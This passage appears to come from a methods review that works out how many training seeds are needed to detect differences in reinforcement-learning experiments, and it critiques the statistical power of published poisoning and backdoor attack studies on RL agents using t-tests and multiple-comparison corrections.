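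Here $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores between seeds. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm, $\alpha$, and of a miss, $\beta$. With the usual $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the formula becomes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$.

Suppose scores in the earlier example vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 100. About 7 runs of each kind are then enough to establish the 150-point difference between the attack and random corruption. Establishing the 50-point effect of random corruption itself takes about 63 runs of each kind, because the number of runs needed quadruples each time the difference halves.

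*What Broke & Why* (2026) uses this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning in the later stages of model training. With the variation measured there, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per version, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100. The variation has to be measured between independent runs. Scores from different checkpoints or episodes of one run only show variation within that run, and using them can make a result look much more certain than it is.

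Few researchers know the true variation in advance, and a small trial may underestimate it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a trial of five runs could lead researchers to plan for 7 runs when they need 17. They recommend at least 20 runs for the trial. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the variation for eight learning methods on eight simulated control tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average on either side, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five. With ten seeds, it still ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the three runs happened to agree.

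By these standards, the attack studies are mixed. Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and the SWAAP researchers used ten runs per version in their main experiments, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations. That is better than common practice in research that applies deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 such papers and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs and only 22 analysed the variation between them.

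Ten runs are enough to show that an attack works when it reduces a return from 3,496 to 55, but they are often too few to show that a careful design beats a random one. Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend, can be calculated from SWAAP's published averages and standard deviations. By this test, at the 5% level, SWAAP did more damage than the random target on six of the twelve tasks and less on one (robot pushing), with no clear difference on the other five. But twelve tests at that level have a 46% chance of at least one false positive if they are independent. After the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, only four tasks still show a clear difference, all in SWAAP's favour. Outside SWAAP's main experiments, some of the reported variation is between episodes rather than between training runs, so those results are even less certain.

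The number of runs can also overstate the number of independent attacks. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained five generators for each setting and tested each one ten times. The 50 results show how much the victim's training varies, but they include only five training runs of the GAN itself. If one generator had collapsed, it would have affected ten results.

A backdoor attack's average success rate may not be close to the result of any single run. For example, Q-Incept's 60.1% average on Pacman at the smaller budget could come from an attack that worked in three of the five runs and failed in the other two. In that case, the true chance of a run succeeding could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Reporting each run separately would be more informative than the average.

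The same calculation gives the number of runs needed to test the federated GAN properly. Suppose noise with matched statistics lowered throughput by 30%, compared with 36.5% for the GAN. If the throughput loss had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, about ten runs of each attack would be enough to establish the difference. With a standard deviation of 10 points, each attack would need about 38.
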